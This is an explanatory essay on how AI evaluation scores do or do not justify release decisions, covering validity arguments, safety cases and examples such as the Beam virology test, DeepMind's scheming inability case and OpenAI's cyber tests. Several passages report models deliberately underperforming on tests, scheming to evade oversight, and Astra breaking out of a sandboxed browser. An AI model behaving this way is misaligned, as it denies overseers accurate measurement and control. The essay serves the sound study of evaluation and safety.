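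Nobody in this debate seems to defend the strictly task-level reading as a basis for decisions. Freiesleben and Zezulka quote with approval the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who thought that almost every interpretation of a test score generalises beyond the observations made. The strict reading is more tempting as a way to dismiss an unwelcome result. A company can object that an alarming result shows only how the model did on those items, then forget the objection when the next result is good, even though the objection, if sound, applies to both.

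### Could a decision do without the extension?

A defender of the strict reading might point to tripwires. For example, a developer and a regulator could agree in advance that any model scoring above 50% on a certain test gets stricter safeguards. Applying the rule would then only require comparing the model's score with the threshold. Regulators do use benchmarks in roughly this way. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes how the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk.

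With a tripwire, people make the inference earlier, when they choose the test. A rule based on crossword puzzles would be just as easy to apply, but it would be silly, and the only way to explain why is to say that skill at crosswords has little to do with helping novices make weapons. Choosing a biology test instead relies on a view about what models that do well on it can do outside the test.

An advantage of making the inference early is that the company commits itself before it knows the result, when it has less reason to dispute the inference. But the inference can go out of date while the rule stays the same. Eriksson and colleagues' review of about 100 critiques of benchmarks includes research showing that developers can deliberately make a model underperform on tests. Such a model would score below the threshold, and someone would have to notice that the threshold no longer separated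 the dangerous models from the rest.

Another reply is to test the deployment task itself, which works well for narrow products. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an algorithm that detects a rare disease. It is useful if it finds the disease and avoids false alarms among the patients on whom doctors will use it. A hospital that tests it on a sample of those patients does not need a theory of diagnostic reasoning. Reynolds similarly points out that a law firm can check how well its lawyers work with an AI tool on a sample of the firm's own cases, and may then be able to ignore the benchmark.

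The hospital and the firm still have to assume that next year's cases will resemble this year's. A strictly task-level reading is harder to use for frontier models, because a general-purpose model has no single deployment task and nobody can responsibly run the tasks that worry evaluators most.

The reply that gets furthest is that one can predict without naming a construct. Machine learning has a standard way to do this, the holdout method, in which researchers test a model on examples they kept out of its training. If the test has *n* examples, the average error on them is

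R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. What researchers want to know is the expected error on new examples,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where X and Y stand for a question and its correct answer drawn at random from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify using the first number as an estimate of the second. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. And there must be enough of them. Nothing in this requires a concept such as "reasoning" or "skill at virology".

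So a construct-level reading isn't necessary for every decision. But this doesn't show that the strict reading is enough, because the three conditions are themselves the added premise that links tested cases to untested ones. The second condition is also a poor fit for most release decisions. Attackers choose their requests, and they have good reason to choose ones the evaluators didn't think of. Ordinary users can break the condition too. Jo and Wilson note that a benchmark typically contains each question in a single phrasing, while models are sensitive to rewording. Even people who ask the same questions in their own words are therefore outside the range the test sampled.

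When the holdout conditions fail, a construct may be useful. If models that are good at finding planted errors are also good at diagnosing failed experiments and designing new protocols, that is a reason to expect similar results on a fourth kind of laboratory problem. But a construct doesn't complete the inference. Reynolds points out that even a well-supported claim about a model's capability doesn't establish whether, for instance, lawyers will catch its mistakes. Each such step needs its own evidence, and evaluators can examine those steps "whether the capability attribution is supported, rejected, or omitted".

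The last reply is to skip the tests and decide by precaution. Given the figures above, a developer who thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is capable should withhold it, even without a test score. This policy is coherent and may be right for some models. But it means that test results don't inform the decision, and the developer still has to base the 10% on something, such as experience with earlier models.

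Withholding every model without testing can also cause large losses, because the developer will keep withholding safe models. In the invented units, withholding a hundred safe models is as bad as one wrong release. With a 10% prior that a model is capable, always withholding has an expected loss of 9 units per model. Suppose instead that the developer releases every model that scores low on the protocol test and withholds the others. If 5% of capable models and 90% of incapable ones score low, the expected loss falls to 5.9 units, of which 5 come from releasing capable models. If 20% of capable models score low, the expected loss rises to 20.9 units, and always withholding is better. So the test's usefulness depends on the same link between scores and capability.

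Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 differently. A company that ignored its tests could not have done so unless it had other evidence about the models.

None of these replies therefore refutes Premise 4, and anyone who wants test results to affect the decision still needs an extension. That extension does not have to go through a construct, however, because a well-chosen sample of the real task or a record of how earlier scores compared with later events can also support it.

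### Different theories, different readings

People who agree on the score and on how bad each kind of error would be can still disagree about the decision, because they have different theories of how models work. For example, the model discussed above found 20 of the 100 planted errors. An evaluator who thinks language models mostly recombine what they have read might conclude that this one lacks the relevant knowledge, and expect it to fail on other laboratory problems too. Another evaluator, who thinks models have broad abilities that prompts bring out unevenly, would blame the prompt. A third, who suspects that advanced models recognise tests and sometimes hold back, would find the low score hardly reassuring. In the calculation above, the first evaluator might accept the 5% figure and release the model, while the other two would insist on 20% or more.

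Jo and Wilson show that the theory matters even when scoring a benchmark. Most AI evaluations report the average score, a practice they trace to classical test theory, where an observed score is a true score plus random error and every question counts equally. Item response theory instead assumes that a hidden level of ability determines the chance of answering each question correctly. It allows for some questions being harder than others, and some being better at separating strong test-takers from weak ones. Two models with the same number of correct answers can then get different ability estimates, depending on which questions they got wrong. When Jo and Wilson applied several such theories to the same benchmark results, they got systematically different interpretations.

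Such a disagreement can have large consequences. In the dioxin study, rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than rats that got none. Some toxicologists took this as evidence of a safe dose, since the tumours at higher doses might have been a by-product of liver damage, which small doses don't cause. Others replied that a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal a rise in cancer of one percentage point, which would matter a lot in a population of millions. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a safe threshold set acceptable levels of dioxin about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

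More rats on the same dose would have helped with that dispute, because the two sides disagreed partly about what a small study could detect. The three evaluators might not be helped by more protocols with planted errors, since they could all expect the model to keep failing on those. They need tests for which their theories predict different results, such as the same problems with better prompts, or with a user describing the failed experiment. Jo and Wilson also propose an "Evaluation Card", where evaluators write down the assumptions behind their reading of a score. If the three evaluators had filled one in, they would at least know they disagreed about whether 5% or 20% of capable models would do this badly.

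## What steps lead from a test score to a decision?

If the three evaluators wrote down their assumptions, they would still have to decide which to check. Educational testing has a method for this. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) treats the path from a test performance to a decision as a series of inferences, each with an assumption that might be false. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains the method to people who train doctors and lists four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. The evaluator states the intended conclusion and its assumptions in advance, then gathers evidence on the most doubtful assumptions.

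One example is the virology score in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes Beam, the company's first open-weight model. The score comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed to measure skill at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Beam scored 52%, compared with 21.1% for human experts.

### Scoring

This step assumes that the mark reflects what the model did on the question. Each question offers four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Guessing rarely works, since four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which supports the assumption, as would any check that the marking software reads answers properly.

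Reflection AI found that scoring software sometimes treated clear answers as missing because the model had included a dollar sign. The instructions show models where to put their chosen letters with a placeholder that begins with a dollar sign, and some models copied it. The company now removes the sign before marking.

Refusals are harder to correct for because this test counts them as wrong answers, so a model that knows the answer but declines to give it gets the same mark as one that doesn't know it. Refusals can't have inflated Beam's 52%. But someone reassured by another model's low score would want to know how many of the errors were refusals, especially if users could download the model and train the refusals away.

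### Generalization

The next inference is from performance on these questions to performance on other questions of the same kind. Cook and Hatala's examples of supporting evidence include a sound plan for sampling the questions, a large enough sample, and consistent results across questions.

Beam answered each of 107 questions three times. If the questions were a random sample of virology troubleshooting questions, the 52% would have a margin of error of up to about 9.5 percentage points. The margin would be about 5.5 points with 321 different questions, but repeating a question adds little information about how Beam would do on a new one. Beam's lead over the experts is far larger than either margin. Its lead over Kimi K3, which scored 50.5%, is fewer than two questions per run.

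This step can fail through contamination. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a model can look more capable than it is when test questions resemble its training data. The step can also fail if developers keep adjusting a model based on its results on the same test. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the score may still be informative in that case, but its margin of error can become much wider.

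A simpler mistake is to forget which questions the model answered. Reflection AI left out the 172 of the test's 279 questions that require looking at images, and it restricts its claim to the text-only part. Anyone who drops that qualification assumes that Beam would do as well at interpreting images, such as a photograph of a failed cell culture.

### Extrapolation

Extrapolation is the inference from the test result to performance on other tasks and in other settings, such as helping a novice whose experiment keeps failing. Cook and Hatala point out that people who test doctors in simulations usually want to know how the doctors will do with patients, not in the simulation itself. The evidence they suggest for this step includes how realistic the test is and how well its scores correlate with other measures, especially ones from real work.

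Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider the virology test substantially more informative about real danger than two other common biology benchmarks. Its questions target tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written protocols leave out. But some tacit knowledge is physical skill, which a multiple-choice test can't measure, and making a weapon also takes a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg regard low scores on such benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but call high scores "highly ambiguous".

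One way the step could fail is that each question comes with a list of candidate statements. A novice has no such list to offer the model and, as in Batalis's example of the failed experiment, may not mention the detail that matters. Beam's other results also give a reason for caution. It tied for third among 13 models on the virology test but came eleventh at designing DNA fragments for later assembly, a task that still takes place entirely on a computer. (That ranking is rough, since the task used only ten DNA sequences.)

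Studies of people working in laboratories would be better evidence. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which some participants had a version of Claude and others had only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped. But the pilot had only eight participants, the protocols were basic, and everyone did surprisingly well, so it could show little either way.

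### Decision

The last inference assumes that the performance is a reasonable basis for the proposed action. It can fail even when the other three hold, as Cook and Hatala show with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. The test is highly reliable and its results are strongly associated with the disease, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening. Healthy men often have high readings, which lead to anxiety and unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't improve the outcome. Evidence for this inference therefore concerns the consequences of acting on the result. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, ranks the decision and its implications among the most important inferences.

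AI developers have made different decisions after similar virology results. Anthropic reports that within a year Claude went from below the expert baseline on the virology test to comfortably above it. Results like these were part of the reason Anthropic added precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and Ho and Berg think the precaution was largely justified. Reflection AI's model Beam scored more than twice as high as the experts, but the company rated its biological risk "Limited" and released it on the basis of that rating.

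The two companies needn't disagree about what the virology score shows. Anthropic's threshold concerns whether a model could significantly help someone make a weapon. Reflection AI's rating concerns whether Beam materially increases the risk beyond what comparable open-weight models already pose, several of which have similar scores. A relative standard is weak in one respect, because its baseline changes as new models are released. If every developer compares its model with the last few releases, the total risk can grow a great deal without any single release making a material difference.

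### Where two studies meet

An exam board can plan all four steps together, but evidence about AI usually comes from different groups. A developer might run the benchmark, someone else might test the safeguards, and a customer might study how its own staff use the product. Reynolds argues that the argument combining these pieces of evidence can be unsound even when each piece is sound.

To check a join, Reynolds describes the end point of one study and the starting point of the next using five fields:

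- The object is the thing evaluated. A bare model is one object, and the same model connected to a legal database, with a lawyer checking its drafts, is another.
- The population is the set of cases, defined by a rule for what gets in. "Legal tasks" is too vague to count as a rule.
- The conditions are the circumstances of the evaluation, such as the prompts, the tools and the instructions to reviewers.
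- The outcome is what the study recorded, for example a correct answer, a defect in a draft or a loss to a client.
- The period is the span of time and the software version to which the result applies.

If the two descriptions differ in any field, someone has to provide separate evidence that connects them. Two outcomes can be different even if both are expressed as percentages.

Even when all five fields match, the two studies' assumptions have to be compatible. In particular, anyone linking the studies has to report whatever makes an effect stronger in some cases than in others, rather than average over it. They also have to carry forward the uncertainty from each step. If an argument has four steps, and each has a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the whole argument has only a 66% chance of holding. Studies that share questions, graders or closely related models also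 provide less support than the same number of independent studies would.

### Two studies that never meet

Reynolds invents an example in which two findings are both true. A model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when given the relevant text. Lawyers who follow a written review procedure catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from an AI research application, which has to find its own sources.

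Multiplying the rate of wrong answers by the rate at which reviewers miss errors can greatly underestimate how many defective memos go out. If 10% of answers are wrong and reviewers miss 1% of errors, the predicted rate is one memo in a thousand. But suppose the application overlooks a controlling case, one the court would have to follow, on 20% of requests. Nothing in the draft reveals the omission, and the procedure doesn't require the lawyers to search for missing cases. A fifth of the final memos are then seriously defective, 200 times the predicted rate, although both findings remain true.

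The benchmark never tested whether a system could find the right cases, and the review study counted only fabricated citations. Comparing the five fields would expose the problem: the object, the population and the outcome all change between the studies. To fill the gap, the firm could have someone independently list the controlling cases for each request, and require reviewers to check every memo against the list. (Researchers have measured incomplete answers in commercial legal research tools as well.)

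### Two studies that meet and still mislead

In Reynolds's other example, every field matches. One study compares several systems and finds that those with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts. In a second study, reviewers check drafts from the same systems on the same requests and catch 90% of the defects. But the high-scoring systems mostly fail by leaving out a case, which reviewers tend to miss, while the low-scoring ones mostly invent citations, which reviewers easily catch.

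Some made-up figures show how much this can matter. Two systems each draft 100 memos:

| | Defective drafts | Defects caught | Predicted defects left | Actual defects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring system | 10 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Low-scoring system | 40 | 39 | 4 | 1 |

The reviewers caught 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%. Applying that rate to each system gives the predictions in the table, but they rank the systems in the wrong order. The system with the better benchmark score produces the worse memos after review.

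The correct calculation is

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

Here B is a system's benchmark result, D is the state of the draft and Z is the state of the final memo. Σ means summing over the possible draft states d, which are defective and sound. P(D = d | B) is the probability of draft state d for systems with benchmark result B. P(Z | D = d, B) is the probability of the final state given both the draft state and the benchmark result. All the probabilities have to refer to the same population of systems and requests.

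For the high-scoring system, 10% of drafts are defective and reviewers miss 40% of those defects. If review never introduces a defect into a sound draft, the probability that a final memo is defective is 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%.

The review study, however, reported only P(Z | D), a miss rate of 10% averaged over both systems. Using that rate instead gives 1%. This substitution is valid if the benchmark result adds no information about the final memo once the state of the draft is known, a condition called conditional independence. Otherwise, it gives the right answer only if the errors cancel.

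Reynolds accepts that "defective" was too coarse a category. If the studies had recorded omissions and fabrications separately, the mismatch would have shown up in the outcome field. Reynolds regards this separation as a good repair, but somebody would only think to make it if they knew that reviewers handle the two kinds of error differently. The original data also have to include the type of each error, since nobody can recover it from a published average.

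### A capability test and a refusal test

Beam's biology results are tempting in a similar way. Besides the virology test, Reflection AI ran part of BioTIER, a SecureBio benchmark that measures whether a model refuses dangerous biological requests. Beam scored 64.6% on the requests a model should refuse.

| | Virology test | Refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Beam | Beam |
| Population | 107 troubleshooting questions, none explicitly hazardous | 398 high-risk requests |
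| Conditions | One exchange, no tools | One exchange, no tools |
| Outcome | Exactly the right statements selected | Refused or not |
| Period | The version in the November 2026 report | The same version |

From Beam's test results, the share of dangerous requests that get correct help could be anything from zero to 35.4%. Beam fails to refuse 35.4% of dangerous requests, but the refusal test counts any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even if the answer is nonsense. Beam is also right 52% of the time on questions without explicitly hazardous material. Reflection AI doesn't multiply the two figures to get about 18%, and doing so would be wrong, because Beam may know more or less about hazardous material than about the material tested.

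Running both tests on the same 398 requests wouldn't be enough either. Suppose a copy of Beam that never refused would answer 52% of them correctly. The real Beam might refuse all of those, and users would get no correct help. Or it might refuse every request it would get wrong, plus some it would get right, and be correct every time it answers. The share of requests that get correct help could therefore still be anywhere from zero to 35.4%. Having experts grade the answers Beam actually gave to the dangerous requests would settle the figure for single requests, but not for an attacker who keeps rephrasing them over a long conversation.

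### Composition, convergence and replacement

Reynolds uses "composition" to mean that one study's conclusion is a premise of the next. Studies can be useful together without forming such a chain. To build a composed argument from the virology test, researchers could check whether several models' scores predict how much the models help novices with laboratory work. Another study could start from that amount of help and estimate how much more often the novices complete a whole project. Each connection between studies would need to pass the checks above.

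In convergence, separate studies support the same claim without depending on each other's results. Beam scored 48.5% on a test of molecular biology and 61% on a test about dangerous human pathogens, both well above the figures Reflection AI gives for human experts. Together with the virology score, these results make it more credible that Beam has a lot of practical biological knowledge. The three scores count for somewhat less than three independent findings, because all the tests use the same question style and scoring rule.

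Replacement means testing the model directly in the setting of interest instead of relying on the benchmark. Reynolds imagines an Ontario law firm that tries out an AI research tool on its own past files. For each type of request, the firm wants 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos have a substantive defect. It also rejects any use in which a citation that can't be traced to a source survives review. On questions about whether termination clauses are enforceable, 38 of 200 drafts are defective before review and one is defective after. The upper confidence limit on the defect rate after review is 2.35%, so the tool passes. On questions about how much notice an employee should get, 18 of 200 memos are still defective after review and two untraceable citations survive, so the tool fails. The firm can approve one use and reject the other without deciding whether the model is good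 at legal reasoning.

The firm's study doesn't show whether the benchmark predicts defects. The firm tried only one system, so the benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests and can't explain why some went wrong. To find out, the firm would have to run several systems on the same requests.

Replacement is often the better option when it is available. For biological weapons it isn't, so developers have to rely on composition and convergence.

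### Does this add anything to Kane?

Kane's framework arguably covers all of this already, since he requires the whole argument to be coherent and complete, and an argument with a gap between two steps is neither. Reynolds concedes this and doesn't claim that the theory omits anything. But Kane's summary, "A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link", assumes that the steps form a chain. That has to be checked when different organisations produce the studies and someone else combines them later.

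This seems right, but it makes the contribution more of a checklist than a new theory. Filling in the five fields is largely clerical. It is harder to anticipate which errors reviewers will miss, or which dangerous requests a model will answer well, because that requires knowing the subject. Reynolds proposes comparing evaluators' decisions with and without the audit to test whether it helps them catch faulty links between steps that they would otherwise have overlooked.

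## How do failed test tasks become an argument that a model is incapable?

For years, AI developers justified releases mainly by arguing that their models failed the tests and so could not do serious harm. For example, a model that did poorly on a biology quiz could be presumed unable to help anyone make a weapon. Companies relied on this reasoning implicitly, according to Lawrence Chan of the evaluation nonprofit METR, whose view is reported in Transformer's article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from around the start of 2025. In 2024, several groups of researchers wrote the reasoning out in full so that others could check it.

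The safety case format comes from older industries. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and carmakers and healthcare organisations have since adopted them. The UK's AI institute made them a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

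### The inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who can't walk yet (inability), may be in jail (control), or may be someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security company may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). An inability argument has to hold even if the developer publishes the model and removes every restriction on it.

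Slightly condensed, their standard inability argument has five parts:

1. A red team, which is a group that plays the part of an attacker, lists the strategies by which people or the model itself could cause the harm. The team has to be about as good at finding strategies as they are.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks, safe stand-ins for the dangerous ones. A model that can't do the proxy tasks should be unable to carry out the strategies.
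3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after further training on examples of how to do them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will remain incapable throughout its deployment, even if it learns or people modify it.

In one illustrative strategy, a model earns money and copies itself across the internet until it has substantial resources. The proxy task is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid piecework.

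Only part 3 reports a test result. The logic of the whole can be written as

H → S₁ ∨ S₂ ∨ … ∨ Sₙ

Sᵢ → Pᵢ, for every i

¬Pᵢ, for every i

∴ ¬H

where H means that the model can cause the harm, Sᵢ that it can carry out strategy i, and Pᵢ that it can do the matching proxy task. Part 1 supplies the first line and part 2 the second. Parts 3 and 4 together supply the third, because a failed test shows inability only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. Part 5 carries the conclusion forward in time. The form is valid, so a critic has to attack one of the premises.

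The arrow in the second line points only one way, so a model that passes the proxy tasks may still be harmless. This is why Ho and Berg could call low biology scores a good sign and high scores ambiguous. Choosing how hard to make the proxy task involves a trade-off. If it is easy, any dangerous model would almost certainly pass it, but so will many harmless ones, and developers will soon be unable to use the argument. A harder task keeps the argument usable for longer, but a dangerous model might fail it and do the harm some other way.

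Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which means showing that the model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task. They think an inability argument with a large margin can be strong, and they give the early language model GPT-2 as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they rate the argument's scalability as weak, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. They wrote in March 2024, when existing systems seemed to them "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe in any plausible setting.

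### From a risk model to a score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) develops this argument for hacking. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks that claim into smaller ones until it reaches ones that a test result could support.

Goemans and colleagues first divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. Only the conventional branch of the argument relies on testing the model, since nobody can write a test for an attack no one has imagined. For novel attacks, the developer would watch for trouble after release and be ready to revise the safety case or take the model offline. They concede that harm could happen faster than the developer can respond, and that an open-weight model can't effectively be taken offline. Feakins and colleagues criticize the novel branch for attaching evidence directly to the claim that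 there is no risk, without arguing why the evidence supports it.

The conventional branch runs from a risk model to a result:

| Step | Example in the template | What has to be true beyond the tested tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | A technical person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure | The list includes the easiest ways to do harm, and a model that can't help with those can't help with harder ones |
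| Proxy task | Two sets of hacking challenges, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them | A model that fails the challenges would be of little use against real infrastructure |
| Test setting | The model works as an agent, with some human oversight | Attackers would not get much more out of it with a different arrangement |
| Result | The model scores no higher than the level set for a "cybersecurity apprentice" | The testers drew out the model's full ability, and the level matches what real apprentices can do |

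The hacking challenges are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the contestant has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. They are easy to mark, but the score means little until people have been tested on the same challenges. Goemans and colleagues would ideally have non-experts and apprentices attempt them with only an internet search to help. The researchers admit that study volunteers may not try as hard as criminals would.

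For most of these steps they also list "defeaters", their term for reasons a claim might fail despite its evidence. For example, governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of risk models may have gaps. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose challenges that the model does badly on. A model's abilities may also combine in ways that separate scores don't reveal.

The inference that a model unable to cause easy harms can't cause harder ones seems less reliable than the template suggests. It works well for people, who usually learn to find simple flaws before difficult ones. But a language model might fail at something an apprentice finds easy, such as keeping track of a long session, and still be of real help to an expert who can do that part.

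The template also relies on several claims that a list is complete. One is true by definition, since every attack is either conventional or novel. The template assumes two others without giving evidence: that the developer has considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks, and that careless elicitation and deliberate underperformance are the only important ways a test can understate a model's ability. Goemans and colleagues themselves suggest that uncertainty about completeness may be the central difficulty for safety cases in frontier AI.

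### What the developer has to assume

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them to outside experts. The assumptions it lists for an existing model are that the evaluators have thought of every route to harm, that the proxy tasks are necessary steps towards the dangerous tasks, and that elicitation was adequate.

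The hardest part of this argument is thinking of every route to the harm. If the danger is misuse, evaluators have to find every route that a malicious person would find. Barnett and Thiergart consider this possible in principle, though hard if the attacker is a government. If the danger is a model acting on its own, evaluators also have to anticipate routes that would never occur to a human. A model might do the harm by such a route even if it is bad at the proxy tasks, and Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently rule that out.

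Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for models that developers haven't built yet. Developers hope to catch danger early by testing for precursors, abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. For example, a model can probably write basic programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. Testing for a precursor gives a warning only if the dangerous ability depends on it and the gap between the two, measured in training compute, is large enough for a test to fall inside it. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can guarantee such a gap, because both abilities might arise together from a common cause. Evaluators would also need to track every input that improves models, including data, algorithms and computing power, and forecast the results accurately, which no one yet had a track record of doing.

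If a developer can't justify the assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart hold that nobody should draw conclusions from the results about anything the model wasn't tested on. This strict task-level reading gives a regulator no basis for a decision, so Barnett and Thiergart add a default that development should stop unless the developer can defend the assumptions.

A follow-up paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), goes further and argues that evaluations, at least with current methods, cannot put an upper bound on what a model can do, which an inability argument requires. Taken literally, this claim seems too strong, because hardly anyone doubts that GPT-2 is unable to run a cyberattack. It is much more plausible for models close to a threshold, which are the ones release decisions are about.

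### An outside review of a real case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model, when used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need two things to cause such harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. Tests on proxy tasks indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two.

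*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining this argument. They had little contact with DeepMind and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's natural bias toward concluding that it was.

The reviewers asked whether each body of evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, the same comparison that settled the earlier example of the 100 protocols. For both stealth and situational awareness, they found moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably do what the tests required, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the ability that would matter in deployment. The awareness tests were narrow, the stealth tests overlapped more than their number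 suggested, and nobody had proved that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. It was also unclear what tools and stored information the deployed system would have. The reviewers gave their ratings in words because any numbers would have been highly subjective.

Their most concrete objection is to the first half of the argument, which DeepMind supported by claiming that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at evading it. The reviewers offer two counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Neither incident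 involved stealth. In both, someone had access to a system where one bad change could do enormous damage, and the usual checks failed.

CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the economic floor for severe harm. The reviewers had to set their own floor because DeepMind's safety case didn't define the term. In another paper, DeepMind describes severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and perhaps neither incident meets that standard. Both incidents were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how often deliberate sabotage would succeed. Still, if a careless change can get past review, a malicious one that looks careless probably can too.

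Barrett and colleagues also praised DeepMind for stating a clear top-level claim, avoiding the harder problem of proving that the model was aligned, designing thoughtful tests, releasing them publicly, and naming some of its argument's weak points. They call the case unusually explicit compared with most published justifications for releasing a frontier model. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or had written it as research, so judging it by the standards of a deployment decision may have been harsh.

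In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and four others imagine a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The company could build a safety case for the underlying model into its own safety case, but according to the paper, frontier developers do not make such cases available.

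A broader complaint is that testing the finished model is not enough, however good the tests are. The reviewers point out that aviation and medical device regulators would never accept product tests alone. Feakins and colleagues make the same point about aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, with tests as one step among many. AI developers have fewer such decisions to point to, since training produces abilities that nobody designed, but they do have some. For example, Moonshot removed cyber material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Removing the material and then showing that the model fails the tests would be a better argument than the failure alone, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did not fail them.

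### When models begin to pass

DeepMind expected its case to cover immediate successors of Gemini 2.5 Pro for up to four months. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind did not tie this period to anything measurable. Meanwhile, the company would be working to give its models some of the abilities that the argument relied on them lacking, because planning and situational awareness also make a product more useful.

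OpenAI's experience in cybersecurity shows how quickly such an argument can stop holding for newer models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) reports that all three models in the family passed the tests for High cyber capability. Sol, the largest, scored 96.7% on a set of 63 capture-the-flag challenges that OpenAI had chosen because an earlier model rarely solved them. OpenAI therefore argued that the models lacked the next level of capability, Critical. It let Sol search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software for days at a time with a great deal of computing power. Sol found promising flaws and gained partial control over some targets, but it did not produce a complete working exploit of critical severity.

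OpenAI extended this conclusion to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and do worse on proxy tests such as the capture-the-flag set. This inference from one model's failure to another's is probably right here, but a smaller model doesn't always do worse. Terra got the highest score of the three on one of the biology tests in the same document.

Four weeks later OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical capability for its next model, Astra. Nothing had refuted the July argument, but it concerned a different model and was no longer useful for the decision. Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, apparently the Chrome exploit test on which Kimi K3 had scored 32%. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set of tasks from 20 more recent flaws. While working on those, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also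 broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer.

This is a fair test of Barnett and Thiergart's worry about precursors, at least for one transition. Sol's partial successes were a warning, and OpenAI detected the change before releasing Astra, but by then it was already using Astra internally. OpenAI had enough time to protect customers, but not to prepare before it had the model.

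Other evidence suggests that cyber tests now go out of date within months. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents built by the security firm Armadin beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that the firm had dismissed those benchmarks as "totally saturated" by late 2025. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the UK institute found in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months.

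Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on the firm's own, harder test, Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top "elite" category. Those failures can't restore the argument that Astra lacks Critical-level capability, because Astra has already done what that argument must show it can't do. They could only support a claim that Astra falls short of some higher level of danger.

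In biology, too, the argument has shifted from whether a model can help a novice with known weapons to whether it can help an expert with new ones. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology. Terra scored 84.1% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, above the 80% threshold set by experts' consensus answers. OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which is the cautious choice when the aim is to rule an ability out. Sol scored 48% on a test about failed experiments, above the threshold of 36.4%. The models still fell short on newer tests of biological design. For example, when Sol ranked variants of a virus shell by how well they would assemble, its ranking had a correlation of 0.529 with the laboratory results, below the threshold of 0.6 and almost the same as the previous model's 0.528.

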